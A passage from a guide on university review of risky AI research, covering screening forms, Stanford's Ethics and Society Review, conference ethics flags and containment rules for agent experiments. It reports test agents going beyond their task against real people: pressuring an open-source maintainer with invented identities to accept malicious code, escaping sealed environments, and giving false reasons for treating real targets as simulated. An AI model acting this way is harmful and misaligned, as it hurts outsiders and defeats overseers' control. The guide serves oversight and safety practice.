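Conferences can also refer projects for ethics review. After the Minnesota case, IEEE S&P planned an ethics checkbox for authors and another for reviewers, with a standing committee to examine every paper that either group marked. The reviewers' box is the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the authors' judgement. But the experiment is over by the time a paper is submitted. The programme chairs of NAACL, a language-technology conference, concluded in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that ethics review should happen before submission as far as possible, and that a programme committee is not the best group to do it.

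Universities should therefore use the mandatory form as the main trigger for review and tie it to both funding and computing accounts. Self-declaration and referral can catch some of the projects it misses, and both are easy to keep.

### Projects that become risky midway

A screening form describes a project as it was when the team filled it in, so it can miss risks that arise later. Suppose a team gets clearance for an agent that looks for flaws in test software and usually fails. A year later, the team replaces the underlying model with a better one, which may take a single line of code, and the agent now breaks into most of its targets. The grant, staff and project title haven't changed, so nothing prompts the team to fill in another form.

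Northeastern University's *New AI Policy* requires a committee to review certain uses of AI systems but lets people continue existing uses without interruption. The university reviews the systems already in use when a contract comes up for renewal or case by case. This is a reasonable way to introduce a policy without stopping everyone's work, but an experimental agent could change long before a contract renewal prompts a review.

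A university can deal with this by making clearance apply to a particular set-up. The principal investigator should answer the six questions again before the team does any of the following:

- replaces the model with a more capable one, or trains it further
- gives the system new tools, such as internet access, email or the ability to spend money
- moves from test machines or paid volunteers to live networks or the public
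- lets the system run for much longer without supervision
- decides to release something that it had planned to keep.

The team should also complete the form again after an unexpectedly strong result, even if it has changed nothing. During a long project, the team should repeat the form every six months, because model providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. If no answer has changed, this takes a few minutes.

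### Invented example: what the form costs and what it misses

In this invented example, a university starts 600 AI projects a year, and 6 of them could seriously harm people outside the study if they went ahead unchanged. The university's screening form catches 80% of these projects and wrongly flags 8% of the rest.

The form catches 80% of the 6 serious projects (4.8) and flags 8% of the 594 harmless ones (47.5). It therefore flags about 52 projects, of which about 5 are serious, and misses about 1 serious project. Because serious projects are so rare, roughly ten out of eleven flagged teams have done nothing that needs fixing, even though the form is fairly accurate. The research office should tell teams this when it contacts them, so that nobody treats a flag as a finding of guilt.

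If a full review takes 12 hours of staff time, reviewing all 52 projects flagged in a year would take 624 hours. The university can save most of this time by first having one person spend an hour on each project, reading the answers and calling the principal investigator. If a quarter of the projects then go on to full review, the average is 1 + (0.25 × 12) = 4 hours per project, or about 210 hours a year. The person who makes the calls will sometimes clear a project wrongly, so doubtful cases should go to full review.

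The university can also change the form's threshold for flagging a project. It might require two "yes" answers, or flag a project for one "unsure". The table uses an assumed but plausible accuracy for each setting and the same average of 4 hours.

| Threshold | Serious projects caught | Harmless projects flagged | Total flagged | Serious projects missed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 50%, wrongly flags 2%) | 3.0 | 11.9 | 15 | 3.0 | 60 |
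| Middle (80% and 8%) | 4.8 | 47.5 | 52 | 1.2 | 210 |
| Loose (95% and 20%) | 5.7 | 118.8 | 125 | 0.3 | 500 |

Moving from the strict to the middle setting takes about 83 more staff hours for each extra serious project caught, and moving from the middle to the loose setting takes about 320, or eight weeks of one person's time.

Whether eight weeks is too much depends on the harm prevented. If each of the 85 kernel developers spent only four hours on Minnesota's old patches, they lost 340 hours in total, and the university's reputation also suffered. Preventing one such case would therefore save roughly as much time as even the loose setting takes. The stronger objection to the loose setting is that researchers who get too many pointless calls may start to answer "no" by habit, so the form would catch a smaller share of serious projects. A university could reasonably start with the middle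 setting and use a looser one for the biological and chemical question, where a single miss could be far worse.

A real university won't know these percentages in advance. It will soon learn how many harmless projects it flags, but very little about the serious ones it misses. If it picked 50 of the 548 unflagged projects at random and examined them closely, it would have only about a one-in-nine chance of finding a serious one. It would be more likely to find one by checking unflagged projects whose descriptions mention attacks, persuasion or pathogens.

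## Reviewing a flagged project before it starts

A project that still looks risky after the first phone call needs a full societal-risk review, preferably before the team has collected data or built anything. Stanford University has required one, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), for some AI grants since 2020, and has published its procedure and a study of how researchers responded. The ESR grew out of a remark by the philosopher Debra Satz about the gap that IRBs leave. In *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalled turning her remark into a plan for a review tied to grant money. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards grants to Stanford researchers, was the first funder to take part.

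### How the ESR works

Researchers attach a statement of about one page to their grant proposal. They should think about what happens once a company or a government starts using their work. For each risk, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggests three parts: a description of the risk, a principle that researchers in the field should follow to reduce it, and the design decision that puts the principle into practice. Stanford added the second and third parts because, according to Bernstein and colleagues, researchers at first tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

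HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the ESR panel only those it wants to fund, so the panel spends no time on the rest.

At least two panel members read each forwarded proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from another. The first panel had members from nine departments, from computer science and medicine to history and philosophy. Each reader writes comments and scores their level of concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores and decides which teams to clear and which to question further.

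All the teams receive the written comments but not the scores. The comments are anonymous because the reviewers are the researchers' colleagues. Cleared teams don't have to follow the advice. The other teams must reply, and the panel's chairs then handle the exchange, by email if the two sides are close to agreeing and in a meeting if they aren't. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the whole exchange takes one to two weeks.

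Finally, the ESR sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI releases the funds. HAI has the final decision, and its executive leadership settles any disagreement between the researchers and the panel. The panel's advice is therefore no more binding than the ethics committee's was in Zurich, but a Stanford team doesn't get its grant until HAI has decided.

The invented example below applies the three-part statement to the hacking agent that a group tests on a dozen of its own machines.

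| Part | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Someone could misuse the agent. | The agent could attack a machine outside the test network, or a reader could run our code against a hospital. |
| Principle | Researchers should take security seriously. | Nobody should run an attacking agent on a network connected to the internet, or release one without a separate review. |
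| Design commitment | We will follow best practice. | We will use twelve disconnected machines, have IT security inspect them before the first run, and return to the panel before we release any code. |

Stanford tells applicants that the IRB deals with risks during the research and the ESR with risks afterwards. If the agent in this example escaped during a test, it would harm people who are not research subjects while the project was still running, and neither body would clearly be responsible. A university that copies the ESR should state that its panel also covers harm to outsiders during the experiment.

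### Why Stanford used grant money

Because most researchers need money at some point, a grant condition reaches people who would never have asked for advice, and it reaches them early. One researcher told Bernstein and colleagues in an interview that the panel's comments might have changed the project but concerned data the team had already collected.

Other funders also tie money to ethics review. According to its *Framework for research ethics*, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder, considers suspending payments or ending a grant if an ethics committee finds that a project needs such major changes that the council can no longer support it. The EU's ethics appraisal can also delay a grant, and ERC (2025) advises applicants who are unsure about an issue to tick it and explain.

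If a university ties its screening form to computing accounts as well as grants, some flagged projects will have no funder to make the final decision. The university should name an official, such as the vice-president for research, to decide in those cases, and give that person the power to withhold the account until the review is finished.

### What happened in the first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, 35 for small seed grants and 6 for large grants. The panel asked all 6 large teams and 10 seed teams (29%) to do at least one further round. It eventually supported every proposal.

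Some reviews led to concrete commitments. One team planned a large project to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, which pupils would be represented in the data, and whether a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, test them with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity.

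Another project studied buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being, and the panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff. Sarah Billington, the engineer who led the project, said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that her team had not thoroughly considered this. The team began looking at new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data, and expanded its research on privacy.

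The panel was easier to satisfy when the danger came from people outside the project. A team developing a device to sense stress at work first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, the team explained how it would protect its own data, but not what would happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper, although that promise wouldn't bind an employer who later bought the device. Stanford's instructions now also suggest that sensing projects make a stronger commitment to process data on the user's own device.

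In another case, a team wanted to build models that analyse remote-sensing data, such as satellite images, for work on sustainability. The researchers admitted that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that those states already had the means. The panel objected that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it. It made some suggestions but did not ask for a reply.

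Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 seed proposals. These were the commonest:

| Issue | Researchers' statements | Panel's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to the IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected and diverse groups in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
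| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel's column counts only issues that the researchers had not already raised. Panel members found at least one new issue in 26 of the 35 proposals, which is good evidence that outside readers notice problems that a team misses. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous AI research, because Stanford's examples of dual use are mostly about surveillance, and a panel that is good at spotting unfair data may not know whether a hacking tool is new or how a protein model could help someone poison people.

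### What the survey can and cannot show

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received replies from 23 projects. They did not survey researchers on the large grants, which had the most intensive reviews. Of those who replied, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit to it again.

Both figures should be read with caution. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%, so the true share among similar researchers could easily be below half. The researchers were also reporting "influence", which can mean very little. Of 16 grantees interviewed, only four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were major. Six others said it was too early in their projects to tell.

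Of the respondents who had passed without a further round, 37% said they would submit again only if they had to. This is an argument for compulsory review, since these respondents would skip a voluntary one. Everyone who had gone through further rounds said they would submit again voluntarily.

The study had no comparison group, and nobody measured the researchers' attitudes before the review. Some of the teams might have made the same changes without the review. A few participants had applied to the programme because of the ESR, so they probably liked it more than the average researcher would. Researchers may also be reluctant to criticise a review that their funder requires, although the interviewers came from outside the ESR and HAI faculty.

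A survey of researchers also cannot show whether anyone outside the university was safer. In the same survey, 73% agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely. This may be why some of them valued it, but a project can also avoid criticism because nobody hears about it.

A university that starts its own review could get better evidence at little expense. It could introduce the review in half its departments a year before the others and have independent experts rate the research plans from both halves without knowing which plans had been reviewed.

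### The ESR after five years

In 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for advice on research ethics. The CHIPS and Science Act directs the agency to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals (UIDP, *Contemporary Concerns*, 2024). In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on five years of running the ESR to urge the NSF to promote ethical and societal reflection in its grantmaking. Stanford HAI says any grantmaking process can include such reflection, but each institution should tailor the process to its own needs.

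This advice comes from people who built the ESR and work at one wealthy university, so it is better evidence that a review can keep running than that a review works elsewhere. Still, they have learned some practical lessons. First-year researchers complained that they had to start from a blank page, so the instructions now list the most common risks, based on more than 70 proposals, with an example of a principle and a commitment for each. Applicants are also told to leave out matters that belong to the IRB, which appeared in 14 of the first 35 statements.

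The ESR was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 grants of up to $75,000, requires a one-page ESR statement and lists the ESR's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria. Winners of the large grants may also have to complete a review, but Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, which offers teams up to $500,000 in the first year and possibly $2 million more, doesn't mention the ESR in its call or selection criteria. An outsider should ask whether they do, because in the ESR's first year the panel had further questions about every large project.

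### Other ways to organise a review

A university that doesn't want to copy Stanford has several alternatives. They differ most in how early they apply, which projects they cover, and whether they can stop a project.

| Review | When it happens | What it reaches | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | After merit review, before the money | Applicants to participating grant programmes | Recommend against funding; the funder decides |
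| Ethics committee with a wider remit | Before the study starts | Any project that university policy sends to it | Refuse, if the university gives it that power |
| Dual-use committee | Before the work, and again if the work changes | Mainly biology | Stop or change work, where funder rules or university policy require its approval |
| Advisory drop-in | Whenever a researcher asks | Volunteers | Give advice |
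| Conference review | After the work is finished | Papers that authors submit | Reject a paper or set conditions for accepting it |

One advantage of widening the ethics committee's remit is that researchers already know the committee and expect to obey it. Britain has moved some way in this direction. ESRC's *Ethics statement examples* tells applicants to consider risks to people other than participants, such as groups that the results might stigmatise. In the United States, the Common Rule still excludes long-range effects from the committee's review when it acts as an IRB. A university could ask the same people to carry out a second review under its own policy, but it should keep the two decisions separate so that researchers know which rule a refusal rests on. The committee would also need new members, since people chosen to judge consent forms may know nothing about computer security.

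Other organisations, including Stanford and Microsoft Research, have preferred to create a new body. Google DeepMind set up a review committee in 2019, according to *Human participants in AI research* (2023).

A dual-use committee knows more about dangerous materials than any general panel. An American university that has to set up a review body under the 2026 federal biology policy could also have it review AI models that design proteins or pathogens. But a committee of biologists is not suited to judging a persuasion experiment. Most universities would do well to have a small permanent panel for societal risk that calls in a specialist for each case and passes biological projects to the dual-use committee.

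Drop-in sessions reach only researchers who choose to attend, but they are inexpensive and suit those who have a question before they have written a proposal.

### What authors do when a conference asks

Conferences have produced the best evidence on how researchers respond to a general request to consider harm. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

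The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theoretical work, where the organisers allowed this. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, while synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure, but this positive emphasis fits the authors' incentives, since few people want to give a reviewer reasons to reject their paper.

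Some authors did take the task seriously, and they had little guidance in that first year. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist is quicker to complete and easier to compare across papers, but an author can answer it truthfully without changing the research.

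Conferences also let reviewers flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what happened after such flags at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes reviews even for rejected papers. They found 1,857 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, and traced 446 of them to a later public version. They compared the two versions of each paper to see whether the authors had changed the part of the research that the reviewer had questioned.

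Of the 446 cases, 217 showed no relevant change, and in another 153 the authors had mainly changed how they described the work. Together these make up 83%. In the other 76, the authors had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details or adding safety tests. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection.

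The study is strong evidence that reviewers lose most of their influence once they no longer control something the author wants, but the 83% doesn't mean that ethics flags are useless. Nishi and colleagues left out accepted papers, whose authors may have had to make changes before publication, and they couldn't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

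Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags to the next conference they submit to, and that conferences hold an early ethics review before the full paper. Without waiting for the conferences, a university can require its researchers to send any ethics flag to the panel that reviewed the project. That panel will still have some authority over the researchers after a conference rejects the paper.

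Conferences also struggle to find people who can judge these questions. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that ordinary peer reviewers may not be qualified to do so. One solution it describes is a separate ethics committee for flagged papers, like the one IEEE S&P planned after the Minnesota case. Such a committee can delay acceptance until the authors meet its conditions.

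### The AI Scientist: conditions agreed in advance

A review is most useful when it sets conditions that a team can follow and others can check. A good example is the experiment with the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes papers about it. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built the system with academic partners, including the University of British Columbia and the University of Oxford. The team wanted to know whether the system's papers could pass human peer review.

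In this experiment, as in the Minnesota study, researchers sent material to volunteers who check other people's work. But this team had the full cooperation of ICLR's leadership and of the organisers of the workshop that received the papers, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*. The University of British Columbia's ethics board approved the study. The team and the organisers agreed to withdraw the machine-written papers after peer review and to keep them off the conference's public review site.

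The team submitted three papers to the 2025 workshop, which accepted one, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, and Scientific American reported that the paper was judged mediocre. According to Sakana AI, *Nature* published a full account of the system in 2026, so the conditions did not prevent the team from reporting its results in a leading journal.

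Requiring the organisers' consent meant that somebody responsible for the workshop could object to the test or stop it. The ethics board could consider the interests of the reviewers, who were giving their time to an experiment. Withdrawing the machine-written papers kept them from entering the scientific record as ordinary contributions. A university reviewing a similar plan should also decide what to tell the individual reviewers, because an organiser can't consent on their behalf.

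The conditions covered the experiment but not later use of the system, whose code is public. Other people could use it to flood conferences with machine-written papers. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, a talk about the project, Yamada acknowledged the possible influx and called for community norms on AI-generated science. Reviewers assessing societal risk would have had to ask about this before the release, and an outsider can't tell from the ethics approval alone whether anyone did.

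### Objections to reviewing projects in advance

Researchers' main worry is delay, because in AI research another group may publish the same idea a few weeks earlier. The ESR takes one to two weeks, which is short by the standards of grant funding, and about 60% of first-year teams needed no further round. None of the researchers interviewed wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they would not have had time for a more burdensome process.

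The risk of delay grows with the number of projects. Bernstein and colleagues thought that a faculty panel could not handle 400 proposals without some changes, and suggested that staff or junior researchers could filter out about half. A university that screens projects first has already done this filtering. In the invented example of 600 projects a year, about 13 would reach full review, or roughly one a month. The university should still set a deadline for the first response, perhaps ten working days. If the panel misses it, the case should go to the official who makes the final decision, because automatic approval would reward the team whose project was hardest to assess.

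A more serious problem is that panel members lacked expertise and sometimes misunderstood the science. They asked one team how it would share its findings about sea level with nearby indigenous communities, and the researcher explained that the findings were no more relevant to communities near an ice sheet than to others. The panel accepted the answer, and the researcher appreciated being able to talk to "real people" rather than fill in a form. Other researchers were less happy, and one complained that the panel's comments did not show how serious each problem was.

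The panel needs at least one person who could build or attack the kind of system under review. That person may have to come from another university under a confidentiality agreement. The panel's comments should rank the problems and separate required fixes from suggestions. It would also help to give some proposals to two sets of readers and compare the results, because Bernstein and colleagues had not yet tested how consistent the panel's specific concerns were.

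The best-supported objection to these reviews is that they become box-ticking. The NeurIPS statements and the ICLR flags both suggest that many researchers will write something acceptable and carry on as before. One engineer who went through several rounds with the ESR called the last of them "busy work", because the questions were never going to change the research. The best protection is to ask for shorter statements that contain more commitments. An outsider can check a commitment such as "We will use twelve disconnected machines", and the team knows that it must return to the reviewers if it later wants to connect them. The ESR's founders planned to ask for a short update in researchers' annual grant reports, and any university that sets conditions needs some later check of this kind.

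The last objection is about academic freedom. Bernstein and colleagues reply that a researcher whom the ESR turns down can look for money elsewhere. This is a fair answer for one grant programme at one university. But it fails if every funder adopts the same review, as the founders acknowledge, or as soon as a university can also withhold computing accounts.

Researchers were divided. No survey respondent moderately or strongly disagreed with letting the ESR reject an especially problematic proposal, and 11 interviewees supported the idea to some degree, though five of them wanted the ESR to reject a proposal only after the team had a chance to respond. Several engineers were more hesitant. One feared that funding would come to depend on a mixture of scientific merit and "societal good", and another argued that a worrying technology needs more research because somebody will build it anyway.

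That last argument is strong for AI safety research. A project that shows how an agent can escape its controls, or how a chatbot can manipulate people, may look dangerous to a panel but still give others a warning they need. If the panel refuses it, the weakness can remain for someone less careful to find. There is little sign of this happening at the ESR, which eventually supported all of the first 41 proposals it reviewed. But at least one panel member wanted to veto several projects, so the result depended partly on who was on the panel.

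A university can reduce the danger by restricting the grounds for refusal. The panel should be able to recommend against a project only if it can describe a serious harm to people outside the study, explain how the project would make that harm more likely, and show that no reasonable change to the design would reduce the risk enough. It should not consider whether the results might embarrass the university or support an unpopular policy. The official who decides should give the researcher written reasons, and the researcher should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.

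## Containing the system and setting rules for stopping

A promise to use twelve disconnected machines gives little protection if a student later plugs one into the campus network to download a missing file. The review panel has usually finished its work by then, so other people must make sure the team keeps its promises while the system runs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, has given the most detailed public account of a test that went wrong. A university computer science department could easily have used the same set-up.

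### The AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI set agents a security challenge and made 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the model providers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most that the models could do.

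In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The Minnesota researchers had deceived Linux maintainers on purpose, but nobody at AISI had told the agent to deceive anyone.

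On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on Saturday 25 July, and the worst sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI noticed it late because it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live.

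AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reported that the agents' malicious code ran in at least 53 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI also admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that alert people prevented it rather than a technical barrier.

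AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agent could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, but agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too.

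The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models. These rates are rough, partly because some agents found and reused accounts that agents in other runs had left behind. Still, the differences are large enough that a team should repeat the screening form when it changes the model. A short pilot would not be enough, because at a rate of 21%, there is about a 31% chance that five trial runs would pass without an incident.

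AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and AISI controls more closely what agents can reach.
- Monitoring follows each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
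- Test designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and they check that the agent can solve the task in the intended way.

These are AISI's own descriptions of its mistakes and repairs. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Six requirements for a university laboratory

In a laboratory where students do most of the work, a university should require the following before it lets a risky system run.

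| Requirement | What the checker should see | Who checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | An attempt to reach the internet from inside a test machine fails | IT security, before the first run and after any change | The grant, or the university if there is no grant |
| Limited credentials | Accounts made for the test, with an expiry date and a spending limit | Research computing staff | The department; the cost is small |
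| Complete logs | Every prompt, command and connection, stored where the agent can't alter them | Research computing staff, who ask to see a past run | The grant |
| Live watching | A rota with a trained person for every hour the system runs | Principal investigator, with spot checks by the research office | The grant, including wages for students |
| Someone who can stop the run | A name, a deputy, their phone numbers and the time taken in a practice shutdown | Research office | The department |
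| Written stopping conditions | One page, signed and dated before the first run | The societal-risk panel | No extra money |

These requirements overlap with voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for advanced AI.) The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, but a small laboratory can follow most of the advice. They recommend allowing network connections only to destinations on a strict list, and having both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before an experiment begins.

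Someone has to test whether the system is isolated, because the team can be wrong about it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation from an environment that should have been sealed, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. OpenAI reported the same kind of failure at the testing company involved in Anthropic's incidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that an invented target in OpenAI's case had the same name as a real website. A laboratory can avoid such clashes by giving targets names that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

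The team shouldn't count on victims to notice a problem and report it. SC Media notes that two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them.

Credentials need limits even on a well-isolated network. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 thieves stole one of its access keys for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. A spending limit and an early expiry date reduce the damage whether the thief is a person, as in this case, or an agent. Whoever stops a run also needs to be able to cancel the agent's credentials. Participants in a US government workshop pointed out that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use other services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

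Participants at the same workshop discussed why investigators need good records. An AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so a team may be unable to reproduce an incident by rerunning the experiment. AISI could search all 122 runs for similar behaviour because it had kept the transcripts.

Software can do much of the live monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the records of the incident, its new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, OpenAI was testing its own product on a case it already knew. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their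 limits well. A student laboratory should start with simple alarms, such as one for any connection to an unlisted address, and have a person respond to them.

The watcher should pay more attention to what an agent does than to the reasons it gives. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated AISI's test in simulated conditions. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies. A team should still tell its agent what is off limits, since this is easy, but it can't rely on the instruction to contain the agent.

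### Students, supervisors and the bill

IT security and research computing staff should do the technical checks, rather than the student who built the system or the supervisor, who both want results. This holds even though the staff will know less about the experiment.

Any member of the team should be allowed to stop a run without asking, because a mistaken stop would delay the project by perhaps a day, while waiting for a supervisor to answer the phone may let an attack continue. Restarting should require both the principal investigator and someone from IT security. The university should put in writing that nobody will be penalised for a mistaken stop, since a student may not believe a supervisor who only says so.

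Live monitoring is probably the largest running cost. Suppose a group plans twenty runs of eight hours each and pays a trained student $35 an hour to watch them. Watching one run at a time takes 160 hours and costs $5,600. Watching four at once cuts this to 40 hours and $1,400, but the student has to rely more on automatic alarms. Most grant budgets can cover either sum, and the research office should ask the team to include it when applying. The group should run the system overnight or at weekends only when someone is on duty.

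To support students without a grant, the university should pay for one isolated test network that IT security manages and any laboratory can book. This costs less than equipping each group separately, and it gives students a practical alternative to running experiments on a laptop at home, where nobody would check them.

Projects that rent cloud computers need a separate account with no link to other university systems. Isolation in the cloud is often a setting that one person can change in seconds, so IT security rather than the student should control it.

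### Writing the stopping conditions

A team should write its stopping conditions before the first run, because it will find reasons to continue once the results get interesting. Each condition should describe something that even a tired student can recognise at once. "Stop if the agent behaves dangerously" is useless in a hacking experiment, because the agent is meant to attack the test machines.

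For the hacking agent on twelve machines, the page might read as follows.

Stop at once if:

- any test machine tries to contact an address outside the test network
- the agent contacts a person, or uses an account that the team didn't create for the test
- the agent opens a decoy file that has no part in the task
- the logs or the alarms stop working
- the watcher has to leave and nobody can take over.

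Pause and call the principal investigator if:

- the agent breaks into more than eight machines, when the team predicted three
- a run passes its time or spending limit
- the agent seems unable to finish the task by the intended route.

The US agencies also recommend decoys, and their advice on shutdown covers cases where the monitoring itself fails. Pausing after an unexpectedly strong result gives the team time to complete the screening form again. The last condition comes from AISI's experience with faulty prompts. The team can make a pause for this reason less likely by having a person solve the task first.

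Strict conditions will cause false alarms. Ordinary software often tries to contact its maker for updates, which would trigger the first condition. If the alarm goes off every hour, somebody will turn it off. The team should therefore run the machines for a day without the agent, find the harmless connections and disable them.

When a stopping condition is met, the watcher should disconnect the network and then cancel the agent's credentials. The team should keep the machines as they are, because wiping them would destroy evidence. Before a restart, the US agencies advise checking that the monitoring, logs, network limits and shutdown work. The principal investigator should also write down what caused the stop and what has changed since.

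### Realism against isolation

AISI had a good reason for giving its agents internet access. Human attackers download tools and look things up, so an agent that can't do either may fail in tests at tasks it could complete outside the laboratory. If researchers then report that the system is weak, hospitals and companies may not prepare for what it can do.

But an open test exposes people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer in the AISI case had to deal with malicious code and false identities, and got nothing in return. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

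A team can get much of the realism without involving strangers by copying the tools an agent may need onto a local server, building imitation websites and asking colleagues to play the people the agent might try to deceive. The Toronto team isolated its mock network from the internet and still got an alarming result. The follow-up by Järviniemi and colleagues is more relevant because its simulated tests reproduced the kind of behaviour that had troubled AISI. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, and a team building its first simulation might not think to include a maintainer.

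A model may also behave differently if it treats the test as unreal. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated. Mythos 5's reasoning also described the targets as simulated during the original incident, when they were real people.

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports a proposal to test AI agents in stages. The first stage uses simulated networks and invented targets. The next lets agents connect to approved destinations, with decoy data and close monitoring. Agents can access outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval of certain actions.

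A university could adopt these steps and make the first its default. The second should require written consent from the owner of each destination. Before taking the last step, a team should have to convince the official who decides on flagged projects that no simulation could answer the question. A student laboratory without security staff on duty shouldn't take that step with an attacking agent. It can run a sealed test and report the result as a minimum, for example that the agent broke into seven of twelve machines without internet access and might do better with it.

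Even careful isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and then attacked Hugging Face. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented that incident, but that controlling more capable agents will take further research. For now, the known methods matter more to most universities, because their most likely failure is leaving out a precaution that already exists.

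Other kinds of research need different barriers. A persuasion experiment can use a private copy of a forum with people who have agreed to take part, instead of a live forum like the one in the Zurich study. The main danger of a model that designs proteins is in the files it produces, so the team should restrict who can read them and prevent the system from ordering DNA by itself.

### The New York University ransomware prototype

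Researchers can also send dangerous material out of a laboratory during routine work. In 2025, doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at New York University (NYU) built prototype ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files so attackers can demand payment. They called it "Ransomware 3.0" and wanted to show that language models could carry out a complete attack on their own, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

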